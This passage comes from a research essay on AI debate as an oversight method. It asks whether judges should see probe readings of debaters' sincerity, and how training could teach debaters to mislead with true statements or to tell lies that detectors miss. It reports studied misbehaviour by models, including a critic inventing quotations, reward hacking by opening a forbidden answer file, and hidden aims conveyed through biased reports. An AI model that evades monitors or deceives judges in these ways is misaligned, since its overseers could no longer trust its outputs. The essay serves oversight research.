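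Letting debaters dispute a score could prevent some errors. In the fictional-world experiment, the honest debater had no chance to explain that the text didn't mention a dispute over the penalty. A reply might have corrected the oracle's mistake. But in the mock-jury results, the warning removed the scan's influence altogether, which is too large a correction if a detector is imperfect but still useful. Bob could get a correct flag dismissed just by saying, truthfully, that probes sometimes fail. It would be safer for the system to state the error rates and limit debaters to the flagged claim, so that Bob has to give evidence for his two-week figure instead of attacking probes in general.

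Asking for a verdict before revealing the scores would make the judge consider the whole debate first, and would record the verdict it reaches from the arguments alone. People can still change their minds after committing to an answer, as the human judges in the October 2026 study did when they read the debate. A model's first verdict could bias its second if it stays in the prompt, so a separate copy of the model should judge the debate with the readings. The drawback of revealing the scores late is that the judge can't use them to direct its attention during the first reading, so it would need time to go back to a flagged step in a long argument.

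A direct test of the fourth premise would show judges the same debates and flags but vary the stated error rates, using detectors that really have those rates. A flag that is eight times as likely to appear on the wrong side as on the right side should move a judge much more than one that is twice as likely. If judges react about equally to both, as GPT-4.1 did to high and low earlier scores, they are weighing the readings incorrectly, even if their average accuracy improves.

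## What an accurate reading leaves undecided

Even if each probe reading showed exactly how likely the debater thinks its claim is to be true, the judge could still pick the wrong answer. The debater might be mistaken, a long argument might contain a flaw that neither debater can find, or one debater might mislead the judge without saying anything it disbelieves.

### Errors that both debaters share

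*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the system doesn't know its outputs will cause harm. A system is misaligned, for example, if it confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. A perfect probe reading would expose those answers, but it would score a sincere mistake as high as a correct answer.

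Using two copies of one model offers little protection against such mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), each model made several rough numerical estimates for every question. Apart from the error that a model repeated on a question, its answers varied almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging more answers from the same model therefore reduces the random variation but leaves the repeated error.

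A model can also be very consistent and wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the sets, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those sets that answer was wrong. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, but greater scale may not remove this kind of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted the wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while inconsistent errors became much rarer.

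In the passport debate, suppose that the model learned the two-week figure before a backlog built up, and that expedited service now takes six weeks. Alice has to defend Alaska, so she says six weeks although she believes two. She reasonably argues that Bob's figure comes from a web page that nobody has updated for three years, and the judge ends up 76% sure that she is defending the right answer. The probe then gives Bob a high reading and Alice a low one, which accurately reflects that both debaters believe the two-week figure.

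How much the readings should change the judge's mind depends on how often the model is right about such facts. If it is right with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to how convincing the arguments are, the judge should divide the odds in Alice's favour by a/(1 − a).

| Model's accuracy on such facts | Odds divided by | Judge's new confidence in Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 26% |
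| 75% | 3 | 51% |
| 52% | 1.1 | 75% |

If the model is right nine times in ten, the judge should switch to Bob. That policy works well over many debates, but here it overturns a correct verdict, and the judge can't tell this from the readings. The model may also be less accurate on the hard questions that debate is meant for than on ordinary ones.

It is less dangerous for both debaters to be ignorant than for both to hold the same false belief. If the model has no idea how long passports take, a perfect probe reads about 50% for both claims, and the judge knows to rely on the arguments.

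A reading from a different model might catch some shared errors. Tan and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On science questions, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.79 when the model repeated them every time. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the same answers, raised the 0.79 to 0.87. The second model helps because it often has information the first lacks. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer.

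In other studies, different models' errors look much less independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on one set of benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

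The figures are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% covers all the questions on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those that the second model got right. The other two figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. A second model is therefore useful when it knows the answer, but when it doesn't, its agreement with the first is weak evidence. The second model's reading also doesn't show whether Bob is sincere.

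Assigning sides to the debaters offers a different kind of protection. One copy of the model has to look for reasons against the model's own view, such as the age of the web page, that it might otherwise never mention.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even when the model correctly believes that an answer is wrong, it may not know where the argument for that answer fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people about physics. The dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

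Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a number too large for anyone to factor, though a quick test proves that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that the test is far easier to check than a search for factors. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

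They also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false answer F, the debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim with two more in the same way, so every round doubles the number of steps and still leaves exactly one false.

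The table shows what a perfect probe would read on each step if the debaters know that F is false but have no idea where the flaw is.

| Rounds of splitting | Steps | Reading on each step | Chance that ten random checks find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 98.4% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 1% |

After six rounds, the judge sees a reading of about 98% beside each of the 64 steps. Multiplying the readings as if the steps were independent would give a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound, but the real chance is zero because one step is false. The debaters are certain of this, but none of the readings shows it, because each is an accurate reading of only one step.

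A reading on the conclusion would help much more. In the problem Barnes and Christiano describe, an obfuscated argument and a sound one look almost the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably fine, the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. A perfect probe would distinguish them, because the debater defending the argument disbelieves its conclusion only when the argument is obfuscated.

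But the judge would then be relying on the model's opinion instead of an argument. If the model is wrong about the conclusion, as it was in the passport example, the judge won't learn that from the 64 steps. Barnes and Christiano anticipate this trade-off. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because much of what experts know comes from experience. Supervising decisions based on such knowledge may require trusting what a model has learned from data without a debate to verify it.

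The judge could in principle add up the model's doubts about each step to get the expected number of false steps. This is 64 × 1/64 = 1 in the obfuscated argument, but would be less than 0.01 in a sound argument of the same length if the model were 99.99% sure of each step. To use this difference, the judge would need a probe that reliably distinguishes 98.4% from 99.99% confidence, which would be very difficult. Honest debaters may also have doubts about individual steps. In a partial honest argument that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final step to favour the honest side.

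### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the opponent's task. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator only has to give probabilities for them, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim to break down further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, and it has to get the direction right. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

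A prover gains little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose it splits a false answer into eight claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 1/8 chance of being false. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 1/8. If the prover hides the flaw among eight more claims, the error falls to at most 1/64.

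Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero using not much more compute than the prover. For an honest prover to win, the model must be able to answer the smaller claims correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument that needs all 64 of its steps has ρ = 64, because one error anywhere defeats it.

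The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to be safe. Many mathematical proofs need every step, so this could be a serious restriction. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the technical work but replied that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need to support a claim that a system is safe.

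Little practical evidence exists so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to play both roles in debates about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Training failed before Guan and Hou could test obfuscation, so the result is stronger evidence that small models are hard to train in this game than it is for or against the theory.

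Perfect readings would give the model's own probability for every step, which could supply much of what the estimator has to produce. They would still need to be combined with a rule like this one, which rejects an argument when small doubts about many steps together make its conclusion too uncertain.

### Misleading with true statements

A perfect probe also gives a high reading to a statement that is true but misleading. Suppose Bob says that the passport office offers an expedited service, that this service took two weeks last year, and that the traveller leaves in four weeks. All three statements are true, but Bob knows the service now takes six weeks, and the judge wrongly concludes that the passport will arrive in time.

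*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to mislead: fabrication, which adds false content; omission, which leaves out relevant facts; and pragmatic distortion, which misleads through the framing or emphasis of true statements. Of the 50 benchmarks it surveyed for deceptive output from language models, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on distortion. Testing for omission requires someone to specify what the model should have said, and testing for distortion requires judging what the reader would infer. For similar reasons, *Beyond Liars' Bench* at first trained its probes only on fabrications.

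In *Writeup*, dishonest human debaters often broke a physics problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. They found this method even though they had no probe to evade. It worked best when they set the framework and the honest side could only attack it.

Scoring each claim could make such tactics more attractive. If Bob says the service takes two weeks, he gets a low reading and probably loses the point. If he says it took two weeks last year, he gets most of the same effect without the low reading. A debater that knows about the readings and wants to win has good reason to replace its lies with selected truths. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about deceptive systems in general, which may prefer true but misleading statements because these are the hardest to detect and penalise. The judge would still be somewhat better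 off, able to rely on the facts both sides state and having to worry only about what they leave out.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show formally that a correct verdict and accurate statements still leave a debater a lot of freedom. They give the debater a task, such as winning, and a second, hidden aim. It chooses the strategy that maximises

Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success at the task, Ψ measures progress on the hidden aim, and λ is the weight it gives to that aim. It considers only strategies that keep its expected success at the task above a set level. For example, a debater might have to show that a bridge is unsafe while also wanting the judge to blame neglected maintenance. Suppose there are six accurate findings, three about rust and three about flood damage, and any three are enough to prove that the bridge is unsafe. There are 20 ways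 to choose three findings, and a perfect probe would score them all equally. The debater can choose the three about rust.

Their main results concern a debate about a long computation, in which one debater reports a probability for each step and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. The first debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives the answer the debater defends. But over T steps with shifts of size Δ, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling. A debater that halves the shift can therefore still convey the same amount of information by using about four times as many steps.

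A perfect probe might catch those shifts, because the debater internally represents its reports as slightly inaccurate. It would not catch the behaviour in another of Holland and colleagues' examples, in which a program has to find any marked entry in a list. The program searches one half of the list slightly more often when a hidden bit is 1. Every entry it returns is correct, but which half the entry comes from is evidence about the bit.

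These results have limited bearing on Bob, because the verdicts in Holland and colleagues' setting are usually correct and what the debater reveals about the hidden fact may be true. The results show how much freedom accurate statements leave a debater, but not that selected truths can win a debate for the wrong side. The debates in *Writeup* are better evidence that they can.

### What the opponent can do about omissions

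The simplest answer to an omission is for the opponent to supply the missing fact. Alice knows that the service now takes six weeks, and she gains by saying so. Her statement also gets a high reading, so the judge now has four claims with high readings and has to work out that the last one makes last year's figure irrelevant. The readings don't help with this, because they measure sincerity rather than relevance.

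Alice can also press Bob to state what he has only implied. If she asks whether a passport the traveller applies for today will arrive in time, "yes" gets a low reading and "no" concedes the point. If Bob evades the question, the reading isn't useful, but the judge can see the evasion. A broader question, such as whether a debater has left out anything that might change the judge's mind, works less well because every advocate leaves things out, so both debaters would have to say yes.

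The debate rules need to allow such replies. Barnes and Christiano noticed that when a debate has to continue with one of the opponent's claims, the honest debater can't attack a misleading implication if every claim is true. They added a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said, and let the debaters argue about it. In *Writeup*, both debaters present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's, so neither side alone sets the framework.

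Holland and colleagues' remedy also goes beyond single claims by letting the opponent challenge the average drift across the last W reports, even when no single report is far enough off to challenge. In their analysis, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shifts are large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Detecting shifts half as large takes a window four times as long and more work by the verifier. In an ordinary debate, the equivalent would be letting Alice object that Bob's evidence all points one way, even if she accepts every piece of it.

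But an opponent won't correct every omission. Alice may not know the missing fact or may run out of space. She also has no reason to mention a fact that helps neither side, such as that both trips cost more than the traveller can afford. A shared hidden aim is a more serious problem. If both copies of a model want the judge to blame neglected maintenance, neither gains by pointing out the flood damage, and their readings will be high throughout.

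### Using readings and arguments together

Readings are evidence of whether a debater is sincere. The judge has to get the reasons from the arguments, which are also the main way to find errors and omissions. When a reading and an argument seem to conflict, the judge can ask whether the debater's sincerity or the reasoning is in doubt.

If Bob gets a low reading on a factual claim, the judge should ask him for evidence. If he produces a current notice from the passport office, the notice should count for more than the reading, because the model may have been wrong. If every step in an argument gets a high reading but the conclusion gets a low one, the judge should treat the argument as unproven, even if nobody can find the flaw. If every claim on both sides gets a high reading, the judge should stop looking at the scores and ask which facts matter and what neither debater has mentioned.

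## Training assigned debaters when the judge sees readings

The fifth premise of the case for access is that the other four still hold after developers have trained the debaters to win. The argument against it has four steps:

1. In training, a debater's reward follows the judge's verdict.
2. The verdict follows the readings, at least in part.
3. A debater assigned the wrong answer cannot win by becoming honest.
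4. Training therefore favours anything that makes this debater look less suspicious without making it honest.

Nobody appears to have trained assigned debaters with a judge who sees their probe readings. The nearest evidence comes from debate training without readings and from training with lie detectors outside debate.

### From the verdict to the reward

The first step is true by design, because debate training rewards debaters for convincing the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, the reward for a speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's side. Calculating this reward doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is why debate is attractive as a training method.

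The second step depends on how much the judge trusts the readings. If the judge ignores them, training puts no pressure on them, but there is also no point in showing them. The more the judge trusts them, the more a debater gains from a clean reading. The earlier judge is 76% sure of Alice after the arguments, and the detector flags 80% of debaters on the wrong side and 10% of those on the right side. Suppose the judge sees only the detector's result for Bob, and Bob's reward is the judge's final confidence in his answer. If Bob is flagged, his reward is 0.04. If he isn't, the odds in Alice's favour shrink by a factor of 0.20/0.90, and his reward is 0.59. A more accurate detector would miss fewer lies but increase the reward for each lie it missed. If it caught 99% of wrong-side debaters and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, Bob's reward when unflagged would be 0.97.

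In the third step, "honest" could mean two things. Bob could make only true claims and still defend Bali, and readings encourage this by penalising claims he disbelieves. But if he were also honest about the answer, he would tell the judge that passports take six weeks and that Alaska is the better choice, and his reward would be close to zero.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice. Their models could give an honest answer, which paid r if a checker accepted the evidence for it, or bluff, which always paid b. If the checker accepts a share p of the honest attempts, the simplest form of their rule is that honesty survives training when

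pr/b > 1

They tested the rule on logic puzzles, computer code and school mathematics, using models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. No run that started above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing. Some runs that started just below 1 also recovered, because practice raised p before the honest attempts disappeared.

In an assigned-side debate, a debater on the wrong side can answer honestly only by admitting that the side is wrong, and p is the chance that this admission wins. Since p is about zero, increasing the reward for winning doesn't help, and practice can't raise p much.

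### Whether rewarding the right side balances this

One reply is that the experimenter assigns sides at random, so the model defends the right answer half the time. Training then rewards honest advocacy as often as dishonest advocacy, or more often if the right side usually wins.

However, common training methods compare a speech only with other speeches for the same side. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, generates several responses to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose Bob writes four speeches for Bali, and three score 0.04 while the fourth, which has no flag, scores 0.59. The average is 0.18, so training strongly reinforces the fourth. Alice's speeches usually score 0.96, but this has no effect because they belong to another group. In the 2024 self-play study, each training example was likewise a pair of speeches defending the same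 side of the same question.

The reward is also the same whether the fourth speech had no flag because Bob made only true claims or because the probe missed a lie.

Some of what the model learns on one side could still spill over to the other, since both debaters share their weights. Bottman and Oblomkov measured such spillover. In one of their logic models, an update on one type of problem initially shifted the verdict on a second type almost as much as on the first. The spillover faded as the model settled on its answers to the first type, and after 11 to 18 training steps in the runs they tracked, it no longer outweighed the direct reward on the second. Spillover from the right side of a debate might similarly encourage honesty at first, but the debater's prompt states which answer to defend, so the model can learn a separate habit for each case.

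The reply is stronger when it is about the opponent. Training that makes Bob a better liar also makes Alice better at exposing him, so the honest side might still gain more overall.

### Debate training without readings

The self-play study found some evidence of this in 2024. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on assigned-side debates about stories. Judges became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, whereas training consultants produced no clear gain. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories than before this training. When a different judge scored them, their win rates followed almost the same pattern (correlation of 0.98, against 0.51 for consultants), which suggests they had not just learned one judge's quirks.

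So training with assigned sides helped the honest advocate more than the dishonest one, at least when the debaters were small models and the judge could see quotations. The gain doesn't seem to come from rebuttals, since judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge.) One copy solved a mathematics problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The solver chose which answer to defend, but the critic was rewarded only for votes against that answer, even when it was correct.

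Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two.

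The solver could always win honestly. Even when its prompt told it to give wrong answers, training led it back to solving problems correctly, apparently because that persuaded the judge more easily.

The critic had no such option when the solution was right. Its default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded, and it behaved like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. It often quibbled over the wording of the question, and with a weaker judge it regularly invented quotations. The researchers also had to limit its critiques to 150 words, because it won almost every debate with longer ones.

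The reward made the critic less honest despite an explicit instruction to be honest, which is the best available evidence for the third step. The solver still improved, so a dishonest advocate doesn't have to ruin the training. This was possible because the judge could discount much of what the critic said. If a critic learned to make false claims that received clean readings, the judge would have less reason to discount them.

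### Rewarding models with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave test the fourth step most directly. They asked whether using a lie detector to label training data makes a model honest or teaches it to avoid the detector. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's records show that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

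They simulated two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while expensive ones recognise lies and prefer the truth. A linear probe, trained on 5% of the examples, decides which responses go to an expensive labeller:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | +2 |
| Truthful response | +1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The simulated labellers then choose between the two responses at random, with

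P(prefer the lie) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

where R is the reward from the table. They prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie, Cundy and Gleave report about 5%, although the formula gives 12% with these rewards. A truthful response keeps its +1 even if the detector flags it, because the expensive labeller corrects the mistake.

Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on these preferences, mostly using the largest. Whether the models became honest depended on three factors.

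When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO gave deceptive responses more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than 90%, the models were mostly honest. In one run with a 95% detection rate, 8% of responses were lies, compared with 93% in a run with a 57% detection rate.

GRPO lets a model explore by trying its own responses and learning which ones score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model only on a fixed set of response pairs, so the model gets much less feedback about what the detector misses. At realistic detection rates, models trained with DPO were deceptive less than 25% of the time.

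**Closeness to the starting model.** GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was fairly honest. With a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one produced undetected lies in about 90% of responses. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

In the 57% run, the model lied almost all the time because training had led it to lies that the detector usually missed. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie earns 2 − 3t, which is less than the +1 for the truth whenever t is above one-third. Lies no harder to detect than those in the dataset would have been caught 57% of the time and earned only about 0.29 each on average.

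These experiments used one dataset, simulated labellers and small models, and found no clear trend with model size. The models trained with GRPO learned from a reward model, which was trained on the labels to predict the reward, so they never received the detector's verdict directly. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model better information, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies instead of 60% before training produced honest models. A judge who sees every reading could give debaters still more precise feedback, so debate training might need an even better detector.

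Using a judge who takes flags at face value is also closer to a variant in which true statements that get flagged earn −1 and no expensive labeller corrects the error. In preliminary tests, this variant gave similar results up to a detection rate of about 90%. Above that, deception rose again as false positives became common.

### What changes when the truth cannot win

Cundy and Gleave's models could always earn a reward by telling the truth. Bob, using the numbers from the earlier example, cannot:

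| | Admits the truth | Lies and gets a flag | Lies and gets no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave's models | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Bob, assigned the wrong answer | About 0 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

A perfect detector would make telling the truth the best choice for Cundy and Gleave's models, but Bob would still do better by misleading the judge with true statements than by making an admission. Detector accuracy, which did the most to make their models honest, therefore can't make Bob fully honest. Limiting exploration and keeping him close to the starting model could still slow the changes that training makes in him and preserve the probe's calibration, but they don't affect which speeches earn the most reward.

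Experiments by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also suggest that an honest alternative matters. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles whose target was in a file the model was told not to open. The model could earn the full reward by opening the file, or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When Fel and colleagues subtracted an internal probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

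The probe also remained fairly accurate when its score affected only the reward, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. Accuracy fell to 0.57 when training also adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the score. A newly trained probe reached at least 0.97 in every case. A debate judge's verdict would affect only the reward, so the smaller drop is the better comparison. But these models, like Cundy and Gleave's, could succeed by being honest.

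Training can make a probe's threshold unreliable even when the reward doesn't use the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on one of their logic models, then applied it unchanged to ten versions of that model that had learned to bluff. It still ranked true cases above false ones, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original threshold, it classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true. A judge who saw only flags would have missed most of these bluffs.

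FAR.AI is more optimistic about probes under ordinary reinforcement learning. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, it argues that models would find it harder to hide from probes than from monitors that read their text, because models need their internal representations to do their work and because training usually puts less pressure on those representations than on outputs. The second reason is weaker when probe readings help determine the reward. FAR.AI also thinks the research does not yet support using lie detectors to oversee training.

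If readings influence the reward and sides are assigned, the fifth premise looks doubtful. The judge relies on a particular probe with known error rates, and the debater assigned the wrong side gets more reward whenever that probe misses a lie. A new probe may well find the truth in a trained debater, although long training could weaken even that, as some of the fine-tuned models described earlier suggest. If training also changes the character that a model plays outside debates, as the persona selection view implies, the habit of lying in ways the probe misses might spread beyond debates.

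### Keeping readings out of the reward

The simplest alternative, mentioned earlier, is to give judges the readings only after training. Training then doesn't reward Bob for a clean reading, but the readings also can't make the reward more accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov's results show that developers would have to recalibrate the probe after training. They would also have to avoid choosing between trained models by how clean their readings look, because that would bring back some of the pressure to produce clean readings.

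Whether the honest or the dishonest advocate wins therefore depends on their arguments. The self-play study suggests that training would then slightly favour the honest side, but the 2026 critic shows that the dishonest side would still learn to mislead.

A middle course is to use a probe only to discard training examples. *Drop the Act* (2026) does this with a probe for reasoning that is only for show. Attempts that score above a threshold don't directly affect the model's update, even if their answers are correct. In debate, this would stop training from reinforcing Bob's flagged lies, but training would still reinforce the unflagged ones that win, so the dishonest advocate would still gain, though perhaps more slowly. Discarding bad attempts isn't always enough even when there is an honest alternative. When Fel and colleagues removed every attempt that had opened the forbidden file, training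 prevented the model from opening it in only one of three runs.

Developers could also let the judge see one probe's readings during training and hold back another probe for audits. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring of this kind. If the judge's probe flagged fewer and fewer of Bob's false claims while the audit probe flagged as many as before, developers would know that training was favouring the dishonest advocate. They would need a second set of labelled debates, and the two probes might share weaknesses. An audit would also reveal the problem but not fix it, and if developers kept retraining until the audit looked good, they would gradually select for debaters that pass it.

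### Choosing a side or conceding

Honesty can again be a winning strategy if debaters can choose which answer to defend. In the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judges accepted wrong answers less often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also accepted right answers slightly less often. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. The study involved no debater training, so it shows only how a judge responds to these formats.

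Letting debaters choose sides has two drawbacks. Both may pick the same answer, and then neither has a reason to look for problems with it. Debaters may also sincerely pick the wrong answer. In the self-play study, the debater picked the right answer 66% of the time when it was allowed to choose before self-play training. Training under this rule should therefore strengthen honest debaters, but it will also strengthen some who are honestly mistaken, and a truth probe can't identify those.

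Letting one debater choose is not enough if the other can win only by disagreeing, as the critic in the 2026 study shows. Allowing the debaters to agree may not be enough either. In preliminary experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that versions with draws did no better than training without a critic. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), however, shows formally that setting debaters against each other can be worse for learning than having them cooperate. It also finds that learning through debate is very sensitive to errors in the verifier's feedback, which is a reason for caution about adding imperfect readings.

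Another option is to keep the assigned sides but reward a debater for withdrawing a false claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) tested something similar outside debate. Its system used probes to find doubtful claims in text by Gemma 3 12B, then asked the model to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes, run on the original model's activations, were used to reward good retractions and corrections. The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and most of the rest came from adding its corrections to the text as it wrote. The model had no opponent and gained nothing by defending a mistake, so conceding was much easier for it than it would be for Bob.

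The reward for conceding a debate would have to be large enough to tempt Bob but not Alice. In the earlier example, Bob gets a flag 80% of the time, so by arguing for Bali he earns 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.59, or about 0.15 on average. Alice earns the remaining 0.85. With a reward of 0.30 for conceding, Bob would do better to concede and Alice to continue. But if Bob learned to avoid flags completely while the judge still trusted the old error rates, he would earn 0.59 and Alice 0.41, so any reward that persuaded Bob to concede would persuade Alice too.

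Bottman and Oblomkov saw a comparable problem when they rewarded two models too much for finding bugs in programs. After 100 training steps, both models said that about half of the correct programs had bugs. The researchers had more success when they started with a large reward for honesty and reduced it later. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward, but the same model fell to between 4% and 15% when trained with that reward from the start. Rewarding concessions could therefore favour the honest advocate, provided that developers start early and keep checking how often the probe misses Bob's lies.

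### Reading a frozen copy during training

The judge's readings could also come from a frozen copy of the model. Bob could then improve his reading only by changing his words, which Alice and the judge can examine too.

Frozen models have worked well when there was an honest way to succeed. One of Fel and colleagues' methods scored the number puzzles with a separate frozen model. They then tested the models on chess puzzles, which also had a forbidden answer file. The models trained with the frozen scorer solved 71% of the chess puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for models trained with scores from their own activations.

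But Cundy and Gleave's detector also read a frozen model, and many of their models still learned to deceive the detector. A frozen copy doesn't reward admissions, so on its own, training still favours a dishonest advocate who can find the right words. It also requires a second model to process every speech, and it can't detect beliefs the debater acquired during training. It would be more useful combined with rewards for conceding, because it would remove one way for Bob to avoid flags and so help keep the reward attractive to him but not to Alice.
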